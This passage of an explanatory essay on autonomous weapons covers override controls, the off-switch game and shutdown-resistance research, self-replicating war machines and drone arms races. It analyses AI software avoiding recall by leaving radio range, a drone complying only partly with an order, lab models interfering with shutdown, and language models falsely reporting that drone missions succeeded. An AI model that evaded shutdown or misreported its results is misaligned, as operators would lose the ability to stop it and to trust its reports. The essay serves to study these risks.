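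The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a patient who signs a directive accepts the risk that it will fit the circumstances badly, whereas a commander's directive puts most of that risk on other people. A directive also mainly settles who is responsible for an attack, and it may not stop one. If it requires the weapon to stop attacking when a ceasefire begins, the weapon still has to receive notice of the ceasefire, which the directive cannot provide if jamming has cut the weapon's link.

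### When waiting is more dangerous

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that certain ones are safe only because they do not wait for people. If a gun can hit an incoming missile only in the last two kilometres of its flight, and the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has less than seven seconds. Requiring the crew to approve each burst would probably lose the ship. Hawley criticises the Patriot but agrees that heavy missile attacks require a high degree of automation. He adds that operators can also trust a system too little and interfere when they should let it work.

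After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. If it had, people might have died because of the override, even though it worked as intended.

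The argument from speed is convincing for a warship under missile attack in open water, where there are few bystanders and the missile will hit within seconds. It does not apply to a drone hunting for trucks, which can usually circle for another minute at no risk except losing the target. It also did not fit the Patriot very well in 2003. The designers had taken its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system for fighting off a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where almost anything incoming would be hostile. In Iraq, the Patriot faced nine missiles in a month, among tens of thousands of friendly flights.

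A military can try to get the benefits of both modes by using automatic mode only during a heavy attack, but then someone has to recognise when the attack has ended and remember to switch back. Hawley complains that the Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it has begun. Designers could add such points, such as requiring approval for any target on a route that friendly aircraft use. The crew would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each, provided that planners had entered those routes into the software.

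## Whether a weapon's software could resist being stopped

Mistakes, missing information and broken machinery explain the accidents described so far. Some researchers worry that a weapon's software could also act to keep people from stopping it. The weapon might then carry on even if an operator pressed the right button in time.

A weapon whose software resists being stopped is different from one with no stop function. The original Harpy cannot obey a recall because it has no way to receive one, and nothing in its software works against its owner. Software resists being stopped only if the prospect of a stop leads it to do something that makes the stop less likely to work. Suppose two uncrewed patrol boats have left radio range, one because its planned route went behind a headland and the other because its software calculated that a recall was likely and changed course. Only the second boat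 resisted. A satellite link would let the owner reach the first boat, but it might not help with the second, whose software could try to avoid that link too.

### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

A weapon's software could resist being stopped even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct. A machine that pursues a goal usually cannot achieve it once it is off, so staying on can become a step towards almost any goal. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

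Suppose the patrol boat's software ranks plans by the number of submarines the boat can be expected to find in a month. If the boat stays in radio range, there is a 30% chance that its owner recalls it on the first day and it finds none. Otherwise it finds ten, so staying in range scores 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the boat goes out of range, it misses useful reports from its base and finds only nine, but nobody can recall it, so that plan scores 9. Software that picks the highest score therefore takes the boat out of range. This happens because its designers forgot to include the owner's ability to recall the boat in the score, not because the software fears being switched off.

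The calculation works only if the software represents a recall as a possible event, links it to a lower score, controls something that affects how likely a recall is, and chooses between plans by their predicted results. This does not require consciousness, only an entry in the boat's software that sets the number of submarines found after a recall to zero. Without that entry, the calculation would not favor plans that avoid a recall.

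Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that arguments of this kind often deal with one goal at a time. A system may have several goals, and some may give it reason to obey. If the boat's designers deducted five points for leaving radio range, leaving would score 4 to staying's 7, and the boat would stay. This is a good objection to the claim that every goal-seeking machine will resist shutdown. But the designers have to think of the deduction and make it large enough, because with a deduction of one point, leaving would still score higher, by 8 to 7.

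### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a different solution, which is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows *U*. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields *U*.
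- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can wait, and the person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A person who judges correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields *U* in the first case and 0 in the second. On average, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better if *U* might be either positive or negative.

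For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The three options are worth:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching off: 0

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should wait, because the person will block the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for a person who errs with any given probability. If the person errs 20% of the time, good actions go ahead 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, so waiting is worth

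0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

Waiting is still the best option, and it remains so until the person errs about 43% of the time.

The kind of mistake an operator makes also matters. If the operator approves every attack, good or bad, waiting is worth −2, the same as acting. Such software would have no reason to wait for the operators described in the previous section who press a button by reflex.

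The same is true if the switch is triggered at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to lightning, which switches a robot off whether or not its action is good. For a weapon, a stop command forged by an enemy carries no more information than lightning, since the enemy would send it whether or not the attack was a mistake. Software that cannot tell forged commands from real ones therefore has less reason to obey any of them. Good authentication would help keep the enemy out and give the software more reason to obey its owner.

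### A weapon that is certain of its mission

The system has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, but the system's estimate of how likely the action is to be good changes.

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
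| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A system that is certain which action is best has no incentive to let a human overrule it, because a perfect judge would choose the same action and anyone else might choose a worse one. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

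Resistance to being stopped is more worrying in a weapon with a fixed mission. Suppose its software counts every destroyed radar as +10, whatever else happens. When a ceasefire begins, the commander no longer wants radars destroyed, but the software still counts each one as +10. It would treat the commander's stop order as an error that loses it 10 points. The danger comes from combining a fixed mission with software that can make plans about its own shutdown and act on them. The Harpy has a fixed mission, but its software does not make such plans.

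Designers could build in uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system with too little confidence in its own estimates will be ineffective. They also assume that asking has no drawbacks, whereas a weapon that asks may lose its target or reveal its position. Suppose asking reduces the value of waiting by 4 and the person errs 20% of the time. At an estimated 60% chance that the attack is good, the value of waiting falls from 3.2 to −0.8, and the software should switch itself off. At 80%, waiting is worth 1.6, less than attacking, so the software should attack without asking.

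The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that bypassing even a perfectly rational person can be the best policy. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. Matching code scores +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system and scores −5, while old code on the new system scores −1. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person should approve only on the new system, and the average score is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is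 1.75.

A drone and its operator could similarly each have information the other lacks. The drone's infrared camera might show soldiers whom the operator cannot see, while the operator might know about a ceasefire that nobody has entered into the software. A policy of attacking without asking could then do better on average and still break the ceasefire. Garber and colleagues show that the system can always safely wait if the person has all the information it has. They also find that giving the person only some of the missing information can make the best policy wait less often, so a slightly better video feed would not necessarily help.

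*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes another approach, in which shutting down on request takes priority over the task and any agents the system creates must also accept shutdown. This suits weapons better than an approach based on uncertainty, because a commander usually wants a weapon to stop even if its software rates the order as a mistake. However, the weapon would also obey a forged order that passed its checks.

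Thorstad discusses a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains software to have no preference about how long it runs. The method worked well in simple computer games, but he points out that it reduces performance whenever a longer run would be useful. A military might object to a drone that had no preference between patrolling for two hours and patrolling for five.

### The "stop button problem"

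In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Alycia Colijn and Heramb Podar apply this reasoning to weapons and warn of the "stop button problem". In their view, a system may develop goals, such as self-preservation, that serve its mission but conflict with human values.

The paper reports no experiment and no accident involving a weapon. Its only case is the invented unit that ignores a recall, and the only source it cites for the problem is a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on the theory of designing correctable agents. This evidence is enough to show that the CCW draft text overlooks a possibility, but it does not support the broader conclusion that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons.

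The case may be one of badly ranked instructions rather than resistance. The system has a standing order to defend and a new order to withdraw, and its programmers could fix the conflict by ranking the order to withdraw first. If the software then acted to avoid receiving that order, that would be resistance. The case also assumes that the stop order has to pass through the software that plans the mission. A separate circuit could disconnect the firing mechanism when it received a valid code, regardless of the mission, provided that the planning software could not control the circuit or its receiver.

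Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, but Thorstad thinks the evidence is far too limited to show that future systems would do so in a catastrophe.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which implies that under certain assumptions a system will try to prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome of staying on. Thorstad replies that being asked to stop can change what a system prefers. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and a system that gives weight to what people want may comply.

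This reply is less reassuring for weapons than for AI in general. Thorstad asks whether a system would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, and such a catastrophe would defeat most goals people might give it. But a weapon that keeps fighting for an hour after a ceasefire may not defeat any of its programmed goals. His reply also depends on designers having given the system some concern for what people want, and a weapon's designers may have given it only a list of targets.

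### What today's weapons can plan

The software in most weapons today does not resist being stopped. In the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, image-recognition software finds possible targets in satellite or drone video and draws yellow boxes around them, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A user then selects a target and orders the strike. The recognition software labels images and does not predict what will happen if someone switches it off.

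Autopilots keep some information about themselves, such as position, speed and remaining battery power. They use it to reach a point or target, and do not compare what would happen if the operator recalled them with what would happen if nobody did. The American Archer AI drone, like the Ukrainian drones with the TFL-1 module, can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from its maker, Neros.

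In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) expects serious control problems with newer systems that use AI agents, meaning software that interprets goals given in ordinary language, makes plans and uses other programs to carry them out. But he accepts that a drone following waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction.

### If AI agents direct a fleet

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into tasks for a whole fleet (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). By November it had advanced the programme, aiming to let one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

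So far, officials and companies describe narrow roles for general-purpose AI. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) cites people familiar with the contest as saying that OpenAI's model would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. Several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. A separate system, Agent Network, uses AI agents to search intelligence and present options to commanders. The system does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

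An agent that directed the fleet itself would meet more of the conditions for resistance. It could process messages about its own shutdown, and it would have many possible actions, some of which might affect whether a stop order worked. An operator who wanted to stop 50 drones might also have to rely on the agent to pass the order to each of them. Switching off the agent would not reliably stop the drones, because they might continue with their last instructions. A direct stop channel to each drone would bypass the agent, though jammers could still block the channel.

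Ordinary errors, which don't require the model to have any goal of staying on, are a more immediate problem. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* describes trials in which language models commanded drones. In 62 of 123 failed trials, the model reported success to the operator. The paper attributes many of the failures to the researchers' own software. In the trials, a model without a clock could keep time only by repeatedly checking. An operator might therefore be told that every drone had stopped while some were still attacking, and a 30-minute limit would be unreliable if the model had to count the minutes.

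Where designers put the stop instruction also matters. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes a research system for controlling drone swarms. The conditions for ending a mission safely are in a fixed text that the system's language model receives at the start. Unlike a circuit or a separate program, this text cannot force the model to stop.

Sahoo describes a failure that would be harder to notice than outright refusal. In his hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds three of them false sensor data. The commander tells the three to ignore the supposed target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo proposes measuring compliance by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change, and sending harmless test orders during missions to catch a low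 ratio early. A low ratio would mean that the drone had not fully complied, but it could have either resisted the order or merely planned badly.

If engineers test a weapon's shutdown command 1,000 times before deployment and it works every time, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the same system under the same conditions. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that the assumptions behind them hold less well for AI agents. An agent that stores memories changes from week to week, and its objectives may shift under pressure. They recommend making narrower claims about what tests have proved, enforcing limits while the system runs, and setting expiry dates for test results.

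The tests also need to define what counts as stopping. *The Law of Stop* (2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can halt with a button, with a process plant, which has to shut down in sequence. An armed swarm is more like the plant, because cutting power immediately could drop drones and their warheads on people. Designers could require every drone to stop attacking immediately and then fly to a safe landing area. Without such a rule, if a drone kept flying after a stop order, investigators could not easily tell whether its software had resisted the order or was guiding it to a safe landing.

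## Whether war machines could supply, repair and multiply themselves

To keep a war going without people, machines would need a steady supply of energy, ammunition, spare parts and replacement machines. Engineers are closest to supplying energy without human help and much further from supplying the rest.

### Energy from the sun, the wind and plants

The solar-powered drone Zephyr holds the record for the longest flight. It took off from Kenya on 20 February 2025 and stayed up for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, according to *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) by AALTO, the Airbus subsidiary that builds and operates it. Solar panels run the motors by day and charge batteries for the night.

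Zephyr still depended on people. Controllers in Britain and the United States worked in three shifts a day, FlightGlobal reports, and an undisclosed problem forced them to ditch the aircraft in the Indian Ocean. An earlier Zephyr crashed in a storm in 2022 after 64 days in flight. AALTO is aiming for flights of 200 days, according to Aerospace America. The aircraft has a wingspan of 25 metres but weighs only 70 kg, so it could carry a light weapon at most.

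In April 2026 a solar drone carrying a radar and cameras took part in a US Navy exercise and flew for 8 days and 14 minutes. Bad weather then drained its batteries, and it ditched in the sea north-west of Cancún and sank. Its maker, Skydweller Aero (2026), still says the flight validated "perpetual, solar-powered flight". The American company Sceye (2026) reports that its solar airship completed a 30-day round trip to Japan.

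Uncrewed vessels can operate for longer. Saildrone 1079, a research vessel, sailed the tropical Atlantic for 370 days and covered 11,910 nautical miles, according to Sail-World Cruising. It averaged about 1.3 knots, half of walking pace. The T38 Devil Ray, a 38-foot American motorboat, can exceed 50 knots, but it averaged just over 4 knots on an eight-day mission, according to MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore*.

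Machines powered by sun or wind tend to be slow or light because they can collect little power for their size. In a sunny place, a square metre of solar panel yields roughly one kilowatt-hour a day. A tank with a 1,100-kilowatt engine, such as the American M1 Abrams, would need a day's output from about 1,100 square metres of panels to run for one hour at full power. That is an area larger than four tennis courts.

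A weapon that mostly waits needs far less energy. If someone put explosives on a sailing drone, it could stay dangerous for a year without fuel, like a sea mine that moves. The energy problem makes an army of solar-powered tanks implausible, but it does not rule out weapons that lie in wait long after a war.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), which Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Brief Project Overview* describes as a land vehicle that would find plant matter and burn it for energy. Another company was to build the engine first and then the equipment to cut and collect the plants, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Biomass based robot to feed power itself*. In 2009 the companies announced that they had finished the first phase and had to assure the public that the robot would not eat people. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot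 to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* said the hard part was still to come. The project seems to have ended without producing a robot that could gather its own fuel.

Engineers have had more success with automatic refuelling. DARPA's *Defiant* is a 180-foot ship designed to spend up to a year at sea with nobody aboard. In September 2025 it rehearsed refuelling at sea by receiving water through a fuel connection, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. Nobody was on *Defiant*, but the design still relies on people aboard the supply ship. In 2026 the US Navy used a towed robotic connector to capture, refuel and release a T38 uncrewed boat repeatedly, as Seapower Magazine's *Naval Warfare Center Showcases Unmanned Refueling at Sea* (2026) reports. On land, commercial docking stations can recharge a small drone or exchange its battery. These systems reduce the number of people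 who handle fuel or batteries, but someone still has to fill the tanker or keep the station connected to a power supply.

### Ammunition and repair

A weapon usually runs out of ammunition long before it runs out of fuel. The Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds and fires up to 75 a second. At that rate it is empty in about 20 seconds, and sailors have to reload it. Some tanks load shells from a rack into the gun automatically, but people still fill the rack. An attack drone that explodes on its target can be used only once.

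Repair is the main obstacle for machines that stay out for months. In October 2025 the manufacturer Teledyne and Rutgers University launched *Redwing*, an underwater glider, on what Rutgers University's *Sentinel Glider* calls a five-year mission. Three months later something at depth, probably a large animal, damaged its buoyancy control system, and it could no longer dive. It drifted across the Atlantic for four months until a passing sailing ship picked it up, according to Rutgers University's *Redwing recovery* (2026). A crew with spare parts might have fixed it within days.

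A short calculation shows why long missions are hard. Suppose a ship breaks down at random, once every 60 days on average, in a way that it cannot work around. Its chance of getting through a year without such a breakdown is

*e*^(−365/60) ≈ 0.2%

With one such breakdown every 1,000 days, the chance rises to about 69%. Engineers can install two or three copies of important parts, but the machine uses up these spares over time, and a collision may damage all of them at once.

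*Defiant* shows how far designers still have to go. On its first ocean voyage it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. After another 1,000 miles it spent the winter in Long Beach, where engineers modified it to improve its reliability. DARPA says that without a crew to maintain the ship, reliability becomes "the new hardest problem". In November 2026 the company Arc announced that it would provide new electrical and power systems, according to Seapower Magazine's *Arc to Power DARPA's No Manning Required Ship Program* (2026).

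An owner can avoid repairs by treating weapons as disposable and replacing them when they fail. But the supply of weapons would still depend on people unless a factory could make the replacements without human workers.

### How automated are drone factories?

Robots already do some of the precise, repetitive work in manufacturing. DroneXL (2025) describes a Chinese system that drills rivet holes in the bodies of military drones. Three laser beams scan the curved surface, probes measure how much the material bends, and a computer model predicts how the material will react before the drill touches it. *Startup Develops Factory To Print And Glue Together Thousands Of Drones* (Reim) reports on a visit to Divergent Technologies, an American firm that prints car parts and wants military work. The firm says its 23 robot arms can assemble structures faster than it can print the parts.

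Weapons factories still employ many people. In March 2026 the American company Anduril was about to start making its Fury combat drone at Arsenal-1, a billion-dollar plant in Ohio. Reporters who toured the plant saw a mostly empty building with about 22 workstations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) reports that the company expected to employ about 250 people there by the end of the year and more than 4,000 over the next decade.

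PDW, a smaller American firm, designed a factory in Alabama to make as many as 60,000 drones a year, according to SAN's *US company expands drone production at home with Alabama facility*. 256 Today's *'The end of the slow aerospace'* reports that the factory will add more than 500 jobs. The commander of Ukraine's armed forces put Russia's output at 404 Shahed-type attack drones a day. DroneXL also reports that Russia was recruiting 12,000 North Korean workers for its Shahed factory, at $2.50 an hour. If that report is right, Russia was relying more on cheap labour than on robots to expand production.

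These factories also mostly assemble things that other factories make. According to Assembly Magazine, a US Army depot at Tobyhanna can make 500,000 small electric motors a year, enough for 125,000 four-rotor drones, and is installing production lines for circuit boards and wiring. Such a depot makes the Army less dependent on foreign suppliers but still needs wire, magnets and chips, and its production machines come from elsewhere.

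### What a machine needs to copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* appeared in 1966, after his death. He imagined a machine with three parts and a tape of instructions. One part can build any machine that a tape describes, another can copy tapes, and the third controls when the other two run.

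If the tape describes the machine itself, copying takes three steps:

1. The builder reads the tape and assembles a second builder, copier and controller.

2. The copier duplicates the tape without carrying out its instructions.

3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it.

Von Neumann's design uses the tape twice, once as instructions for building the machinery and once when the copier reproduces it as it is. The tape therefore needs to describe only the machinery. If it also had to contain a complete description of itself, that description would need to contain another, and so on forever.

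*Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* explains that in von Neumann's physical model of a self-replicating machine, the builder picks ready-made components such as wires, joints and logic gates from its surroundings. A robot arm in a warehouse full of drone parts could do something similar today, but a weapon that copied itself in a desert would have to make the components from ore.

NASA took up this harder problem at a ten-week summer study in 1980, and Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team designed a lunar factory that would mine the soil, make useful products and build more factories. Freitas (1981) describes how it would grow from a 100-ton "seed" of equipment. If every factory of that size could build another each year, the total would grow from 100 tons to more than 100,000 tons in ten years.

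The central requirement is *closure*, the share of a production system's parts and materials that it can make without outside supply. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, full closure requires a factory to make all its components and all the tools that make them. A factory that uses screws needs a machine to cut them. That machine needs hard cutting edges and accurate bearings, which take furnaces and grinders to make, and the factory must be able to make those too. It also has to make enough of each item, because a factory that can make every kind of part but only half the bearings it needs cannot complete a copy of itself.

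The NASA team argued that closure was plausible, but acknowledged a rigorous proof would need a complete list of the factory's parts, down to the screws and washers. Nobody knew how small a fully self-copying system could be. NASA's abstract for the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as "remotely controlled", so the plan kept people involved.

More recent designs still depend on some outside supply. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is developing machines that could make most of their own parts from lunar material. At first, their electronics, motors and sensors would come from Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* calls these parts "vitamins" because the machines need them in small amounts but cannot make them. A drone consists largely of such parts.

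### When numbers grow and when they level off

Suppose every machine in a group can both fight and build copies of itself. Let *N*₀ be the number at the start, *b* the number of new machines that each existing one builds a month, and *d* the share lost each month. After *t* months the number is

*N*₀ × (1 + *b* − *d*)^*t*

If 1,000 machines each build 0.15 new ones a month and 5% are lost each month, the group grows by 10% a month and reaches about 3,100 after a year. If 20% are lost each month, it shrinks by 5% a month and only about 540 remain. The group grows exponentially only while production per machine exceeds the loss rate, which an enemy will be trying to raise.

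Imports set another limit. If each machine weighs 10 kg and 5% of that must be imported, every new machine needs 0.5 kg of imports. A supply of 1,000 kg a month then allows at most 2,000 new machines a month, however efficient the rest of the factory is. A force of 1,000 machines growing by 10% a month would reach this limit in a little over two years. After that, the number of machines would rise more slowly towards 40,000, where losses of 5% a month would equal the 2,000 new machines.

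The last few percent of closure therefore matter most. With a fixed supply of imports, raising closure from 50% to 95% multiplies possible output by ten. Raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies output by another five, to 10,000 a month. At 100%, imports would no longer limit output, but minerals, energy and space still would.

Real drones do not build drones. When a factory's output is fixed, the fleet stops growing once monthly losses match production. PDW's factory at full capacity would make 5,000 drones a month. If the owner lost half its drones each month, the fleet would never grow beyond about 10,000. The fleet could grow exponentially only if factories built factories. Governments can order more factories, and competition between governments is a much more realistic cause of growing fleets today than machines that copy themselves.

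### The hardest parts to make, and where supply could stop

If the machines need supplies from outside, people could stop them by cutting off those supplies. Chips, motors, batteries and explosives are probably the hardest parts of an attack drone to make from raw materials.

Advanced chips are the hardest parts to make. A plant that makes chips like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs billions of dollars. Production takes hundreds of steps and depends on machines that only a few companies can build. Cruder weapons are easier to make without imports, because a drone that follows a programmed route can use a much older and simpler chip, and a land mine needs no chip.

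Small drone motors usually contain strong magnets made with neodymium, a metal that is difficult to separate from its ore. China makes most of the world's supply. Motors without such magnets exist but tend to be heavier. Battery makers need refined lithium and graphite, and they assemble the cells in very dry air. RDX, a common military explosive, requires concentrated nitric acid, which chemical plants make from ammonia. An automatic factory could make RDX, but it would need a chemical industry to supply it, and an accident could destroy it.

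A part that is hard to make can still be hard to cut off. Governments can restrict exports of a chip that only a few plants make, but smugglers can hide it in a suitcase. If each drone needs a 50-gram computer, a van carrying 1,000 kg of them could supply 20,000 drones, enough for ten months at 2,000 drones a month. The same van could carry explosives for only 500 drones if each needs 2 kg, but more countries can make explosives at home.

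The trade in ordinary electronics makes export controls even harder to enforce. According to SAN, an executive said the small drones that now carry out most strikes use parts "from Amazon and Alibaba". The United States restricts sales of advanced electronics to Russia, yet the investigators in Zaporizhzhia found Nvidia computers. A ban may raise prices and cause delays without stopping production.

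Cutting supplies also works slowly, because it has no effect until stocks run out, and the existing weapons then keep working until they fail or attack. In the example with 40,000 machines, if production stopped and 5% of the remaining machines were lost each month, half would be left after about 13 months. If fighting destroyed half of the remaining machines each month, about 600 would be left after six months. Cutting supplies can therefore keep a war from lasting for decades, but not prevent an attack on a city by drones already in the air.

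The weapons' dependence on human supplies also does not help stop them if the people who control those supplies want the war to continue. A government that fears defeat will keep paying workers and buying chips, so its weapons do not need to sustain themselves.

### Could advanced AI close the gaps?

Some researchers think AI and robots could replace the people in this system. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers. They estimate that more productive workers could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it, and more people in manual jobs could double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. Later, robots would take over the physical work and build more robots. In the last stage, tiny machines would assemble materials, and physical labour could double in days.

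The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and the essay's forecast depends on growth speeding up as robots improve. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doublings took a year each and the doubling time halved after every three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. There would be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years.

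In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a more modest figure with a different method, based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If robots did all the work, the goods that now go to workers could go into building more factories and robots. Suppose equipment worth $100 produces $150 of goods a year, and materials and wear cost $50. The remaining $100 could pay for a second set of equipment. From data on American industry, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, he says he does not regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier.

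A reader of the online forum LessWrong, commenting on the essay *The industrial explosion*, argues that it may greatly underestimate how long a solar-powered factory would need to copy itself. If a solar panel takes a year to produce the energy used to make it, even a system that put all its energy into making panels would need at least about eight months to double. Better panels or other power sources could shorten this, but a doubling time of days would require a very different technology.

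Past proposals are another reason for caution about dates. More than 40 years after the NASA study, the conference abstract *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposed launching a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself. It correctly argues that technology has advanced a great deal since 1980, but nobody has yet demonstrated a factory that makes all its own parts. The newer forecasts deserve more weight than this record alone would suggest, because AI could do much of the design and supervision that earlier planners lacked. They are still conditional, because Binder estimates how fast an automated economy would grow, but not when anyone will have one.

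The forecasts also concern a whole industrial economy, which is much larger than a weapon. Binder's calculation relies on a national economy's mines, power stations, chemical plants and machine-tool makers, and even the American economy imports many of its chips and magnets. If such an economy ran without workers, people could no longer stop its weapons by refusing to work in the factories. They could still shut down a power station or a chip plant if they controlled it, and an enemy could bomb it, because it is large and cannot move. For the machines to keep fighting against everyone's wishes, people would have to lose control of most of an industrial economy as well as the weapons it makes.

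## How an arms race makes stopping costly

People could still stop the drone factories described in the previous section, because people own, staff and supply them. But a weapons build-up can be hard to stop if each government thinks that stopping alone would leave it weaker than its rival. The build-up is then politically self-sustaining, because governments keep paying for it.

A game called the prisoner's dilemma explains the problem. Suppose two rival governments each decide whether to keep building drones. If both stop, each scores 3. If both build, each scores 1. If only one builds, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever its rival does, a government scores one point more by building, so both build and score 1 instead of 3. A binding agreement would help both, but a promise would not, because each could gain by breaking it.

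### How many drones states are building

In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones the following year. In January 2026 a deputy defence minister announced a plan to make more than 7 million that year, according to Online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*. By July Zelensky was claiming that Ukraine made 10 million a year and had a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

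These claims probably overstate actual output. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as production capacity. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* estimate about 4 million drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026. Ukraine also has a reason to quote large numbers, since it is asking its allies to pay for the expansion. But even the analysts' estimates imply growth of 25 to 50% in a year.

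Most figures on Russia's drones come from Ukraine, which is at war with it. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commands Ukraine's armed forces, said in January 2026 that Russia wanted to be able to launch 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day. He estimated its output at 404 a day, as mentioned earlier, or about 12,000 a month. But according to Business Insider, Russia was launching only 5,000 to 6,000 a month, and that number had barely changed in half a year. Either Russia was saving thousands of drones each month or the estimate of its output was too high. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* provides some evidence of saving, as it reports a reserve of about 10,000 older models. According to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026), Ukrainian intelligence said in October that Russia's order for the year exceeded 100,000 drones, which is at least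 about 274 a day.

Estimates of Russia's total drone output are even less certain. TechRadar cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million a year, far below Ukraine's output, but Syrskyi said in January that the two countries were making about equal numbers. TechRadar also puts Chinese production at about 2 million a year, mostly cheap civilian models, without naming a source. China's parts may matter more than its finished drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. China could probably expand military production quickly, but nobody outside the country knows how quickly.

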